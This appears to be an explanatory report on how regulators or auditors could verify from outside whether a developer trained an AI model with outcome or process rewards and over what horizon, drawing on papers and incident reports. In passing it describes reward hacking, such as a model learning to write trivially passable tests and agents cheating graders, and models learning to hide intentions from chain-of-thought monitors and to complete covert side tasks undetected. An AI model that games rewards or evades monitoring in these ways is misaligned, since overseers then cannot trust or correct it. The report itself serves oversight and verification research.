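# Verifying from outside which reward types and horizons were used to train an AI model

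## What an outsider would have to check

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside the organisation that trained a model (the developer), whether the training took place as the developer says it did. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, an inspector or another state. OpenAI observed in 2020 that outsiders can struggle to tell whether an organisation's AI systems reflect its stated principles, and that this ambiguity could encourage competitors to cut corners. Claims about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, are especially hard to check because users of the finished model see its answers but not the rewards that shaped them.

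### How a coding agent learns from rewards

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next fragment from what came before. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to bring the predictions closer to the actual text. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To improve a model's programming, for example, a developer might train it to reproduce ten thousand worked solutions. The training program computes no reward at either stage because it only compares the model's predictions with existing text.

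Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards rather than on text to match. Suppose the developer wants a coding agent, a model that can open files, edit them and run commands without a person approving each step. The developer gives the model software with a bug. The model reads the error message, opens three files, changes a function and runs the tests. One fails, so the model changes the function again and stops. A separate program then reruns the tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

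That single attempt, from prompt to final reward, is an episode. The rollout is the record of the text and actions the model produced during the episode. The program that assigned the 1 or the 0 is the grader, though another model or a person can also fill that role. The developer collects many rollouts of the same task, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the successful ones more likely. The developer then repeats the process with the updated model on other tasks and periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

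Training produces a large volume of records. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes extracting one record per training session, containing every tool result with its text and reward, every error, and the reason the session ended. The developers audited these records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time, across 147 environments (the artificial settings in which the tasks run).

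In the bug-fixing example the reward arrives after the last action, yet it also changes how likely the first action becomes. Opening the right file at the start earns credit for tests that pass much later. The training horizon is the span of actions or time over which a later result can change the reward for an earlier action in this way. In the standard mathematics, the algorithm favours whichever action has the highest expected value of

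r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the actions that follow it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. If γ is 0, only r₁ counts and the horizon is one action. If γ is close to 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the horizon is the whole episode. Length and horizon can therefore come apart: an agent may take 500 actions in an episode and still have a horizon of one, provided that the grader scores each action by itself and no score reaches back to earlier ones.

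### A rule to verify

A hypothetical rule might ban outcome rewards on episodes longer than a fixed number of actions, such as 50. An outcome reward depends on the final result, such as whether the tests pass. The rule would not restrict process rewards, which judge individual steps on their own merits. A developer that trains its coding agent on test results would comply if every episode ended within 50 actions, but would break the rule if it let the agent continue to 200 and still based the reward only on the tests.

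Some people want such a rule because a model trained on distant results can learn plans that earn a high reward in ways its overseers neither intended nor understand. In a small experiment in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests and then code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and training each step without regard to later rewards prevented this. Others dispute that the limit would be worthwhile, and some of their reasons appear in the paper itself. *MONA* says that the method may reduce performance and does not guarantee against such behaviour, and it does not recommend the method for the systems of its time.

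To apply the rule to a single training run, the verifier needs to know how many actions the episodes contained, what the grader evaluated, and how far back the reward was propagated. The rule also has to define a single action, or people could dispute whether a script of forty commands counts as one action or forty. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on.

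None of these facts is visible from outside a data centre. Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips they use. It notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This applies even more strongly here, since two runs may use the same chips for the same week and fall on opposite sides of the rule only because one setting, the maximum episode length, differs.

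### Correctness and completeness

An inspection would naturally start from a declaration, the developer's formal statement of which training runs took place and how each was rewarded. The outsider would have to check that the declaration is correct, meaning every declared run happened as declared, and complete, meaning no relevant run was left out.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. According to its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out in 1993 to strengthen its ability to verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of a state's declaration. The IAEA has acknowledged that until then its system had limited ability to check completeness, which became clear when a clandestine weapons programme was discovered in Iraq.

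A verifier can check whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with the records of the training runs it describes. If a developer declares that run 14 used episodes of at most 40 actions and rewarded passing tests, the verifier can ask for that run's code, rollouts and checkpoints and see whether they match. A single rollout of 90 actions would show that the declaration is false. The verifier would have to check separately that the records are genuine.

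Completeness is the claim that there were no training runs beyond those disclosed. It covers every team, every computing cluster and every rented machine for as long as the rule has been in force. Checking any number of disclosed runs cannot prove the claim, though a single undisclosed run would refute it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove it lacks one. Similarly, it might give a highly credible account of what a particular team has done and still find it very hard to show that no team anywhere is doing a given kind of work.

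Under a rule on AI training, undeclared training may have run on a cluster the verifier already knows about or on machines the verifier has never heard of. The IAEA draws the same distinction for nuclear material. It looks for undeclared production at declared facilities and, in a much wider search, for undeclared activity in the state as a whole.

Completeness is harder to check under the rule on outcome rewards than under a limit on training size. Very large runs are conspicuous. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector has to sample more chips to detect a smaller run, and Shavit does not claim that the scheme can detect small-scale training at all. A forbidden run might be quite small, because a developer could add it to an existing model. The forbidden training might also be part of a declared run. If a developer trains on 147 environments, as with *Avalon-M1*, one environment with long episodes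 and an outcome grader is enough to break the rule, so a list of runs shows little about compliance without a list of environments. The forbidden training may also have been done on a different model, whose outputs were then used as training text for the declared one.

Harack and colleagues name three ways inspectors deal with possible undeclared activity. They start from what the other party has declared, search in parallel for omissions and inconsistencies, and make use of inputs that exist in a known and finite amount. Computing power is such an input, so the more of it the declared activities account for, the less remains for anything undeclared. This leaves less room for a hidden training run but does not rule one out. The IAEA accepts a similar limit in nuclear inspections, holding that absolute assurance is impossible and promising credible assurance instead.

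### When evidence is hard to fake

An outsider would have to check how easily a dishonest developer could produce the same evidence as an honest one. One measure is the effort needed to fabricate the evidence convincingly, divided by the effort needed to produce it honestly. Effort here includes computing power, skilled labour and the number of people who would have to keep quiet. Evidence is hard to fake when this ratio is much greater than one. For a signed letter of assurance the ratio is about one, since a false letter is as easy to write as a true one. It should be higher for a full set of rollouts, grader code and checkpoints, because a forger must make them all consistent with one another and with the finished model.

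Research on verifying training already uses thresholds of this kind. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare two standards for a training transcript, the full record of a run. The older one, proof of learning, requires only that forgery fail if the forger has less computing power than the original run used, so the ratio of forging compute to training compute must be at least one. Their own, proof of training data, requires that no computationally feasible forgery succeed, though they say their methods do not yet provably meet it.

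The stricter standard suits a rule on rewards better. Proof of learning arose from disputes over who owns a model, where a forger has little reason to bother if the forgery costs as much as the original training run. A developer that expects a large commercial gain from forbidden training might still pay that much. The cost of a forgery therefore has to be compared with what the developer stands to gain, as well as with the cost of an honest run.

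It also mainly checks whether what the developer declares is correct. A developer can leave a run out of its declaration without fabricating anything. Omission becomes harder only where the verifier has an independent total, such as the computing capacity of a data centre, that the declared runs must add up to. The developer would then have to fake an explanation for the gap.

### Three kinds of developer

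The minimum ratio depends on who is being inspected. Shavit expects law-abiding companies to comply with rules on training, but doubts that negligent companies, criminal actors and rival governments would. For a rule on rewards, it helps to separate three cases.

A mistaken developer intends to keep the rule but breaks it unknowingly, which can easily happen. In their audits, the developers of *Avalon-M1* searched for sessions that had more than one final result or accepted further results from the environment after the final one. Such faults could make the recorded episode length wrong. They also searched for signs that the model had read the grader's files, in which case the reward may not have measured what the developer thought it did. A mistaken developer will open its records willingly, so the verifier needs access and competence more than protection against forgery.

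The corner-cutting developer knows the rule but finds it a nuisance. It leaves a doubtful run off the list, interprets "outcome" in the way that suits it best, or fails to keep the logs needed to check compliance. It does not fabricate evidence or ask its staff to lie. Records that are moderately hard to fake are usually enough for verifying such a developer's claims, especially if the verifier can compare documents that different teams kept for their own purposes.

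A developer that sets out to conceal a breach plans the cover story along with it, and has money, engineers and perhaps a government behind it. But Shavit, Choi and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all model the party under inspection as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats only when likely to get away with it. The verifier therefore only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. This is still hard, since Shavit wants a monitoring system to withstand government hacking groups that may attack the hardware, the software and the supply chain.

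Current auditing falls well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they can rule out materially significant deception. The paper places the best current practice at the first level, recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Roughly, auditors today can help a developer find its mistakes but cannot guarantee that they would expose one determined to deceive them. With the deeper access of the second level, they could catch a good deal of corner-cutting.

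### What existing research has aimed at

Shavit, and then Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, framed the general problem of verifying training, but researchers have paid less attention to the narrower problem of verifying rewards and horizons. Shavit's list of properties that a verifier could determine includes total computing power, the contents of the training data and "the fraction of steps trained via reinforcement learning". The last is the most relevant, but it doesn't distinguish short episodes from long ones or process rewards from outcome rewards, so a developer could report it accurately and still be in breach. Choi and colleagues concentrate on data, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during the run. Even if a verifier knew for certain which rollouts were used in training, they would not know from that alone what information the grader used to score them.

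Later work addresses reinforcement learning more directly but does not verify the reward. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that issue verifiable receipts for the work they perform. These receipts might in principle reveal whether a developer used reinforcement learning on a model, though they concede that this fact alone may not be very useful. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines whether a developer used a particular prompt in training with rewards that a program can check. Its auditor has the released model and an earlier checkpoint for comparison, but no training logs. However, knowing that a developer used a certain bug report as a prompt does not reveal whether the reward came after 5 actions or after 500.

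## Deciding whether a reward counts as outcome-based or process-based

A rule against outcome rewards on long episodes depends on a verifier being able to tell from the grader's code and scores whether a reward is outcome-based or process-based. A reward of 1 given to a coding agent when the tests pass is clearly outcome-based. Other cases are harder because developers now compute scores for single steps from final results, and sometimes combine step scores into one number at the end.

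### One score or many

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds by the data a developer collects. Let s₁ be the state in which the model takes its first action a₁ (for a coding agent, the prompt and whatever it has read so far), and let H be the number of actions in the episode. Process supervision produces records of the form

(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

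with a score for every action. Outcome supervision produces

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R)

with one number R for the whole rollout. In their setting R is the sum of r₁ to r_H, so both records describe the same rewards at different resolutions.

Jia and colleagues' definition of outcome supervision depends on how many scores there are, whereas the working definition of an outcome reward depends on whether the final result affects the score. The two usually agree, but they can differ when a grader reads a whole rollout and returns one number for how carefully the model worked. Jia and colleagues count a judgement of overall quality as outcome supervision. Under the working definition, that number is an outcome reward only if the final result influenced it.

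The distinction grew out of research on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommended outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two on harder problems. They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model, a model that scores outputs, to predict those labels. They trained a second reward model only on whether each final answer was correct. Each reward model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to new problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the other model. The training sets were not directly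 comparable, but training on steps also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

In that comparison, "outcome" and "process" described only the labels used to train the reward models. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their terms therefore don't cover how a model receives scores during training, which a rule on rewards must specify.

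### Filtering by final answer is a rewarded update

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, write the common training methods in one form. For a question q and an output o, the gradient (the direction in which the training program adjusts the weights) is the average over the training data of

(1/|o|) · Σₜ GC(q, o, t) · ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is the t-th token, or text fragment, of the output, |o| is the number of tokens, and π is the probability the model gives that token after the preceding text. Each ∇ log π term is the direction of weight change that makes its token more likely. GC, the gradient coefficient, scales this change. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Methods differ only in their data source, their reward function, and how the algorithm turns rewards into coefficients.

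| Method | Source of outputs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples that people selected | Always 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Samples from the model before this training | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | Samples from the model as it trains | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | Several samples per question from the model as it trains | Reward relative to the group's average, plus a term that keeps the model near an earlier version |

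In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples many solutions, discards those with wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Discarding a rollout has the same effect on the gradient as giving it a coefficient of 0, although the method looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning because the training program computes no reward during the update. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug ten times and passes the tests three times. Fine-tuning on the three successes sums the same three gradient terms as reinforcement learning on all ten attempts with rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, except that fine-tuning divides the sum by three and reinforcement learning divides it by ten.

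Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect of that difference when the samples come from the model being trained. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Dividing by all the samples increases p itself, dividing by the correct ones increases a quantity close to log p, and GRPO increases roughly the arcsine of √p. All three quantities rise whenever p does, so the methods have the same goal but differ in how much weight they put on questions that the model rarely gets right.

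Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, also treat such filtering as reward-weighted fine-tuning. They point out that without failed examples, training tends to keep the model close to whatever produced the samples, which limits its progress before the developer has to sample again. In *DeepSeekMath*, sampling afresh from the model during training worked clearly better than sampling once at the start. Filtering may therefore train a model less effectively than full reinforcement learning, but it rewards the same thing. If the developer keeps 200-action rollouts because their tests passed, the update strengthens the first action as well as the last.

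The formula alone is too broad to separate outcome rewards from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* treats human selection as the reward function of supervised fine-tuning, and in that sense even training on a textbook solution rewards a correct outcome. A narrower criterion would count filtering as an outcome reward when a model generated the rollouts and the developer chose which to keep based on their final results. Even this would include some work that looks innocent. Before their experiment, Lightman and colleagues sampled solutions, kept those with correct answers and fine-tuned their solution-writing model on them, only to teach it to put one step on each line. A developer could do the same with long rollouts and sincerely believe that it had used no reinforcement learning.

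### Step payments that add up to the outcome

Scoring every step does not by itself shorten the training horizon. With outcome supervision, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the coefficient for every token in that attempt. If four attempts at a bug earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, tokens in the successful attempts get +1 and tokens in the failed ones get −1 (leaving aside the term that keeps the model near an earlier version). In the process version in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scores each step, and a token's coefficient is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, so the first action's coefficient still depends on the scores of every step in the attempt.

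With a particular choice of step scores, the payments reproduce the outcome reward exactly. Suppose that a program estimates the agent's chance of fixing a bug. The estimate is 0.2 before the agent does anything, then 0.5 after its first action, 0.4 after its second and 0.9 after its third. The fourth action completes the repair and the tests pass, which makes the final value 1. If the developer pays the agent for each change, the payments are:

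| Action | Chance before | Chance after | Payment | This and all later payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The four step rewards sum to 0.8, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.2. Each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the tests had failed, the last reward would have been −0.9 and the total −0.2, which is the outcome of 0 minus the same 0.2. The agent cannot influence the starting estimate, so the total ranks rollouts exactly as the test result does. A log of this run would contain four step rewards, one of them negative, even though the episode succeeded and the only objective was to pass the tests.

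The cancellation happens only if each action receives undiscounted credit for all later rewards, as in the last column. If the first action receives credit only for its own 0.3, the final result no longer affects that credit directly. The results of earlier episodes may still affect it indirectly, if the program that produced the 0.5 learned its estimates from them.

### Five graders near the boundary

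Such estimates are common in practice. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They label a step by having a second model finish the solution from that point eight times. "Hard estimation" gives the step a 1 if any of the eight attempts reaches the right answer, and "soft estimation" gives it the fraction that do. For example, if a coding agent opened a file and six of eight continuations from there ended in passing tests, that step would get 1 under hard estimation and 0.75 under soft estimation.

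Math-Shepherd trained a reward model on hard labels, which mark a step as good if at least one sampled continuation from it reaches the correct answer. It then used the reward model's scores as rewards at the end of each step. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward model scored whole solutions. The method doesn't judge a step on its own merits, so a muddled step gets full marks if a good solver can recover from it.

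Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do without step labels altogether. They train a reward model only on whether whole responses are correct, but require its score to take the form

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the reward model gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score splits into a piece for each step. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to any step equals a kind of average, over the ways the reference model might continue, of the score for the finished response. The step's reward is the change in that running total, as in the bug example, and the changes add up to the score for the whole. In their tests, adding step labels of the *Math-Shepherd*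 kind brought no further improvement.

A third method yields step judgements that look more like real scrutiny. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train the grader itself by reinforcement learning. The grader reads a problem and a full solution, reasons about them, marks each step valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a small model's score for locating the first error rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model.

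Fan and colleagues explain this by the link between steps and answers in mathematics, where a grader that checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the right verdict. They expect the effect to weaken where the grader can guess the verdict without checking, or where sound steps only loosely determine success. On agent tasks the gain for the same model was smaller, from 43.7% to 49.1%. The grader's judgements count as process-based if they are classified by content, because they assess whether each step follows from those before it. But all the feedback that improved the grader came from final results, so classifying the judgements by origin would make them outcome-based.

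In another common design, a language model reads the whole transcript and gives it a single score based on a rubric. For the coding agent, the rubric might cover whether it read the error message before editing and whether its change addressed the cause. In the closest experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their step-trained reward model to give one verdict per solution, which they described as outcome supervision. Those verdicts made better training labels than final-answer checking because they penalised solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. A rubric score is also harder for the verifier to classify because the transcript usually contains the test results. A grader that has read "all tests passed" may score the earlier steps higher, and the score alone does not show whether it did.

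The clearest process-based case is *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Farquhar and colleagues train each action on the sum of two rewards, one for its immediate effect and one for an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The overseer may consider consequences any distance ahead but may not use observations of what the action led to, and no later reward counts towards the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives to control all of them. The agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

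An overseer who thinks that opening a file raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 might give that action an approval reward of 0.3. A program trained on thousands of earlier test results might give it the same reward. The reward logs would be identical, although the overseer's number is a human prediction and the program's number summarizes observed outcomes. The difference matters in practice. Farquhar and colleagues report that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes, even if each action is trained only on its own reward.

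A single training run can also use both kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses an answer checker when some attempts at a question succeed and others fail. When every attempt fails, the checker provides no training signal, so the program switches to step scores. Before training, the smaller of the paper's two models failed every attempt on 45.6% of the questions in one mathematics set. A declaration with a single entry for "reward type" could not describe such a run.

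### How much information step scores add

If outcome labels carried much less information than step labels, a ban on outcome rewards would be a ban on a distinct and inferior kind of training. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the statistical gap is modest. They consider a developer that has n rollouts with only a total reward for each. The developer searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals, then uses those step scores as if someone had supplied them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in estimating how well any given policy (a way of choosing actions) performs is at most a constant times

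H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

where H is the number of actions and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data.

The bound grows polynomially with the horizon H. Going from 50 to 200 actions multiplies H^(3/2) by eight, so a developer would need 64 times as many rollouts for the same guarantee. Researchers had expected much faster growth because they assumed that the data had to cover whole trajectories, a requirement that can grow exponentially with length.

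The result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the total is the sum of the step rewards, and that the data come from independent rollouts of one policy. The coverage condition is the most demanding for language models. If the state is all the text so far, the last state and action together identify the entire rollout, so covering state-action pairs becomes as hard as covering whole trajectories. Training on real step scores relies on the same coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but neither then comes with a strong guarantee.

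Jia and colleagues also prove that changes in expected success, measured under any policy, can serve as an optimal process reward, while the level of expected success may not. In the bug example, an agent rewarded 0.9 for every action it takes while its chance of success stays at 0.9 can increase its total reward by taking unnecessary actions. Rewarding only the changes removes this incentive. The theorem means that outcome data and step rewards are partly interchangeable, so the form of the reward gives a regulator only weak evidence of what the developer trained the model to achieve.

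### Four compliance tests

A verifier could classify a reward by when it arrives, what the grader sees, where the grader's labels came from, or how far back credit is assigned. The rule is meant to stop distant results from shaping earlier actions. The second column below is therefore marked "outcome" wherever the observed results of episodes determine which earlier actions the training strengthens. In the rows for *Math-Shepherd*, implicit rewards and the verdict-trained judge, each action is credited only for its own score.

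| Case | Should count as | When it arrives | What the grader sees | Origin of labels | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rollouts that passed | Outcome | No reward found | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Changes in estimated success, with credit for later changes | Outcome | Process | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Step scores from *Math-Shepherd* | Outcome | Process | Process | Outcome | Process |
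| Implicit process rewards | Outcome | Process | Process | Outcome | Process |
| Step judge trained on verdicts | Disputed | Process | Outcome | Outcome | Process |
| Rubric score for a transcript that includes the result | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Process | Outcome |
| Overseer's approval in *MONA* | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process |

Timing is the easiest property to check, because it requires only a list of rewards with step numbers, but it is also the least informative. A timing test gives the wrong answer for the first four rows, and it can also err in the other direction. Agrawal and colleagues describe systems that reduce step scores to their minimum or product and use that single number as the reward for the whole rollout. If people had labelled the steps for soundness alone, the reward would not depend on the final result, yet a timing test would classify it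 as outcome-based.

Checking what the grader is given works for the rubric, because the verifier can ask whether the transcript included the test results. The check fails for *Math-Shepherd* and for implicit rewards, because both reward models score using only the text up to the current step but were trained on the results of other episodes.

Checking where the labels came from exposes both methods, but it does not show how a developer uses the scores. A rubric written by people passes this check even when the grader reads the test results and the reward goes to every action. Tracing the labels also takes judgement. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts step labels into human, automated and mixed. The automated group includes both estimates from final answers and formal proof tools that check each step directly, so automated labels are not necessarily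 outcome-based. The tracing also has to stop somewhere. If the overseer in *MONA* is a language model, its developer may have trained it on the results of other tasks, and a human programmer's sense of a good first move also comes from past successes and failures. One reasonable limit would be to count only results from the kind of episode that the rule restricts.

To check how far back credit reaches, a verifier would change a late result in the record and recompute the coefficients of earlier actions. If an action's coefficient changes, the horizon extends at least from that action to the result. For filtered fine-tuning, this works only if the verifier includes the filter in the calculation, since a failed test would have removed the rollout. *Math-Shepherd* and implicit rewards pass the check when each action earns only its own score. Human-labelled step scores fail it when the program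 sums them over later steps, though a rule on reward type alone would permit them. Flagging them may be right, because Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with step-level rewards still produced multi-step reward hacking.

Suppose a reward counts as outcome-based if it qualifies by either the reach of credit or the origin of the labels. This rule gives the intended answer in every undisputed row, but applying it takes far more evidence than a list of rewards. The verifier needs the code that selects rollouts and turns scores into coefficients, and a history of the labels used to train the grader.

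## What a developer's own training records can show

Developers already store much of the evidence needed to classify a reward. Engineers keep code, settings, scores and rollouts so they can restart a run after a hardware failure or find out why a model got worse. A verifier who could read all of this could answer most questions about reward type and training horizon, if the records are accurate.

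### What a run leaves behind

For a coding agent that learns to fix bugs, the most useful records are these:

| Record | What a verifier can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Grader code and version | What the developer wrote the grader to score |
| Exact input to the grader in each episode | Whether the grader received test results, later actions or the model's reasoning |
| Training history of a grader model | Whether its scores derive from the results of earlier episodes |
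| Filters and token weights | Which rollouts, and which parts of them, changed the model |
| Number of actions and reason for ending | How long episodes ran, and whether the agent finished or ran out of time |
| Reset rules | Whether an episode started afresh or continued an earlier one |
| Discount factor and the code that assigns credit | How far back a reward counted |
| Value estimates at the end of an episode | Whether results expected after the cut-off also counted |

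The first two rows can conflict. A developer may write a grader to judge a single edit, while the program that assembles the grader's input gives it the whole transcript, including test results. Only the logged input would show this. The verifier also needs to know which version of the grader scored each episode, because a developer may fix a grader during a run.

The discount factor γ determines how quickly an action's credit for a reward shrinks as the delay between them grows. If γ is 0.9, an action gets credit for about 0.5% of a reward that arrives 50 actions later. At 0.99 it gets credit for about 60%, and at 1 it gets full credit. These figures assume that γ applies once per action. Some training programs apply it once per token, so the same γ can mean a much shorter horizon.

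Value estimates can extend the horizon past the end of an episode. Suppose that a repair takes 200 actions and the training program divides it into episodes of 40, each starting with the files as the last one left them. No tests run in the first episode, so all 40 logged rewards are 0. Many algorithms then add a value estimate V, a learned prediction of the reward still to come, which makes the first action's credit

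r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ³⁹r₄₀ + γ⁴⁰V

If the value estimate V is 0.7 and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode receives credit for 0.7, which the program learned from whether tests passed much later in other attempts. This technique, called bootstrapping, is standard when a time limit interrupts a task. A list of episode lengths and rewards would suggest a horizon of 40 actions, although the real one extends to the end of the repair. The verifier would need the reset rules and the value estimates to see this.

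### A limit on what graders receive

The closest real test of such records concerns a different limit. OpenAI and Anthropic set themselves a rule that graders should not receive the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains the purpose. Reasoning that training does not directly supervise may contain information that the model's outputs are rewarded for hiding, such as an intention to misbehave, and an automated monitor can then flag it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* argues that people cannot keep monitoring the reasoning by hand, since agents found more complex ways to cheat their graders as the company scaled up reinforcement learning.

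A grader that scores the model's reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. The limit on scoring reasoning therefore applies to what the grader receives, as a ban on outcome rewards does, and one badly configured environment among hundreds is enough to break it.

### Anthropic's repeated leaks

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The faulty environments covered office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for either.

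Anthropic disclosed a second exception. It had fine-tuned the model partly on transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected those transcripts could read the chain of thought. Filtering of this kind acts as a reward, so it also put some pressure on the reasoning. A verifier who examined only the graders' inputs would have missed it.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents. The one with Claude Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

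Anthropic revised its figures in August. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new estimates: 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen, and more models were listed as affected. The April and August figures may count different things, since the August figures cover leaking episodes that Anthropic trained on, and a developer can discard episodes before training. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

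The effect on the models is less certain than the leak. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The model had become slightly better at SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without being caught. Its success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to 3.8%. Mowshowitz reports that by August, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged monitoring of this model's reasoning.

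Redwood Research estimates, while admitting some speculation, that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the 8% error if the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain the chain of thought, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. That chance rises to 82% if 0.2% of inputs contain it, and to 99% if 0.01% do.

For rarer leaks, Redwood Research suggests an automated test in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a rollout and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood thinks a few hours' work would have revealed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. A verifier could adapt the test to a rule on outcome rewards by changing the final result instead and seeing which scores change. Anthropic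 has since begun to hide reasoning from graders by default and add tripwires to them, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI found its breaches by searching records of past training runs. In May 2026 it reported that a system it had built to detect training on the chain of thought had found graders with access to the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account, which Redwood staff had seen in draft. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (rollouts) for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

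Outsiders had not suspected this. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood Research had congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Its evidence was weaker than the scan of OpenAI's logs. An older OpenAI model, o3, had been willing to describe its own intention to misbehave, and staff were reportedly working hard on the problem.

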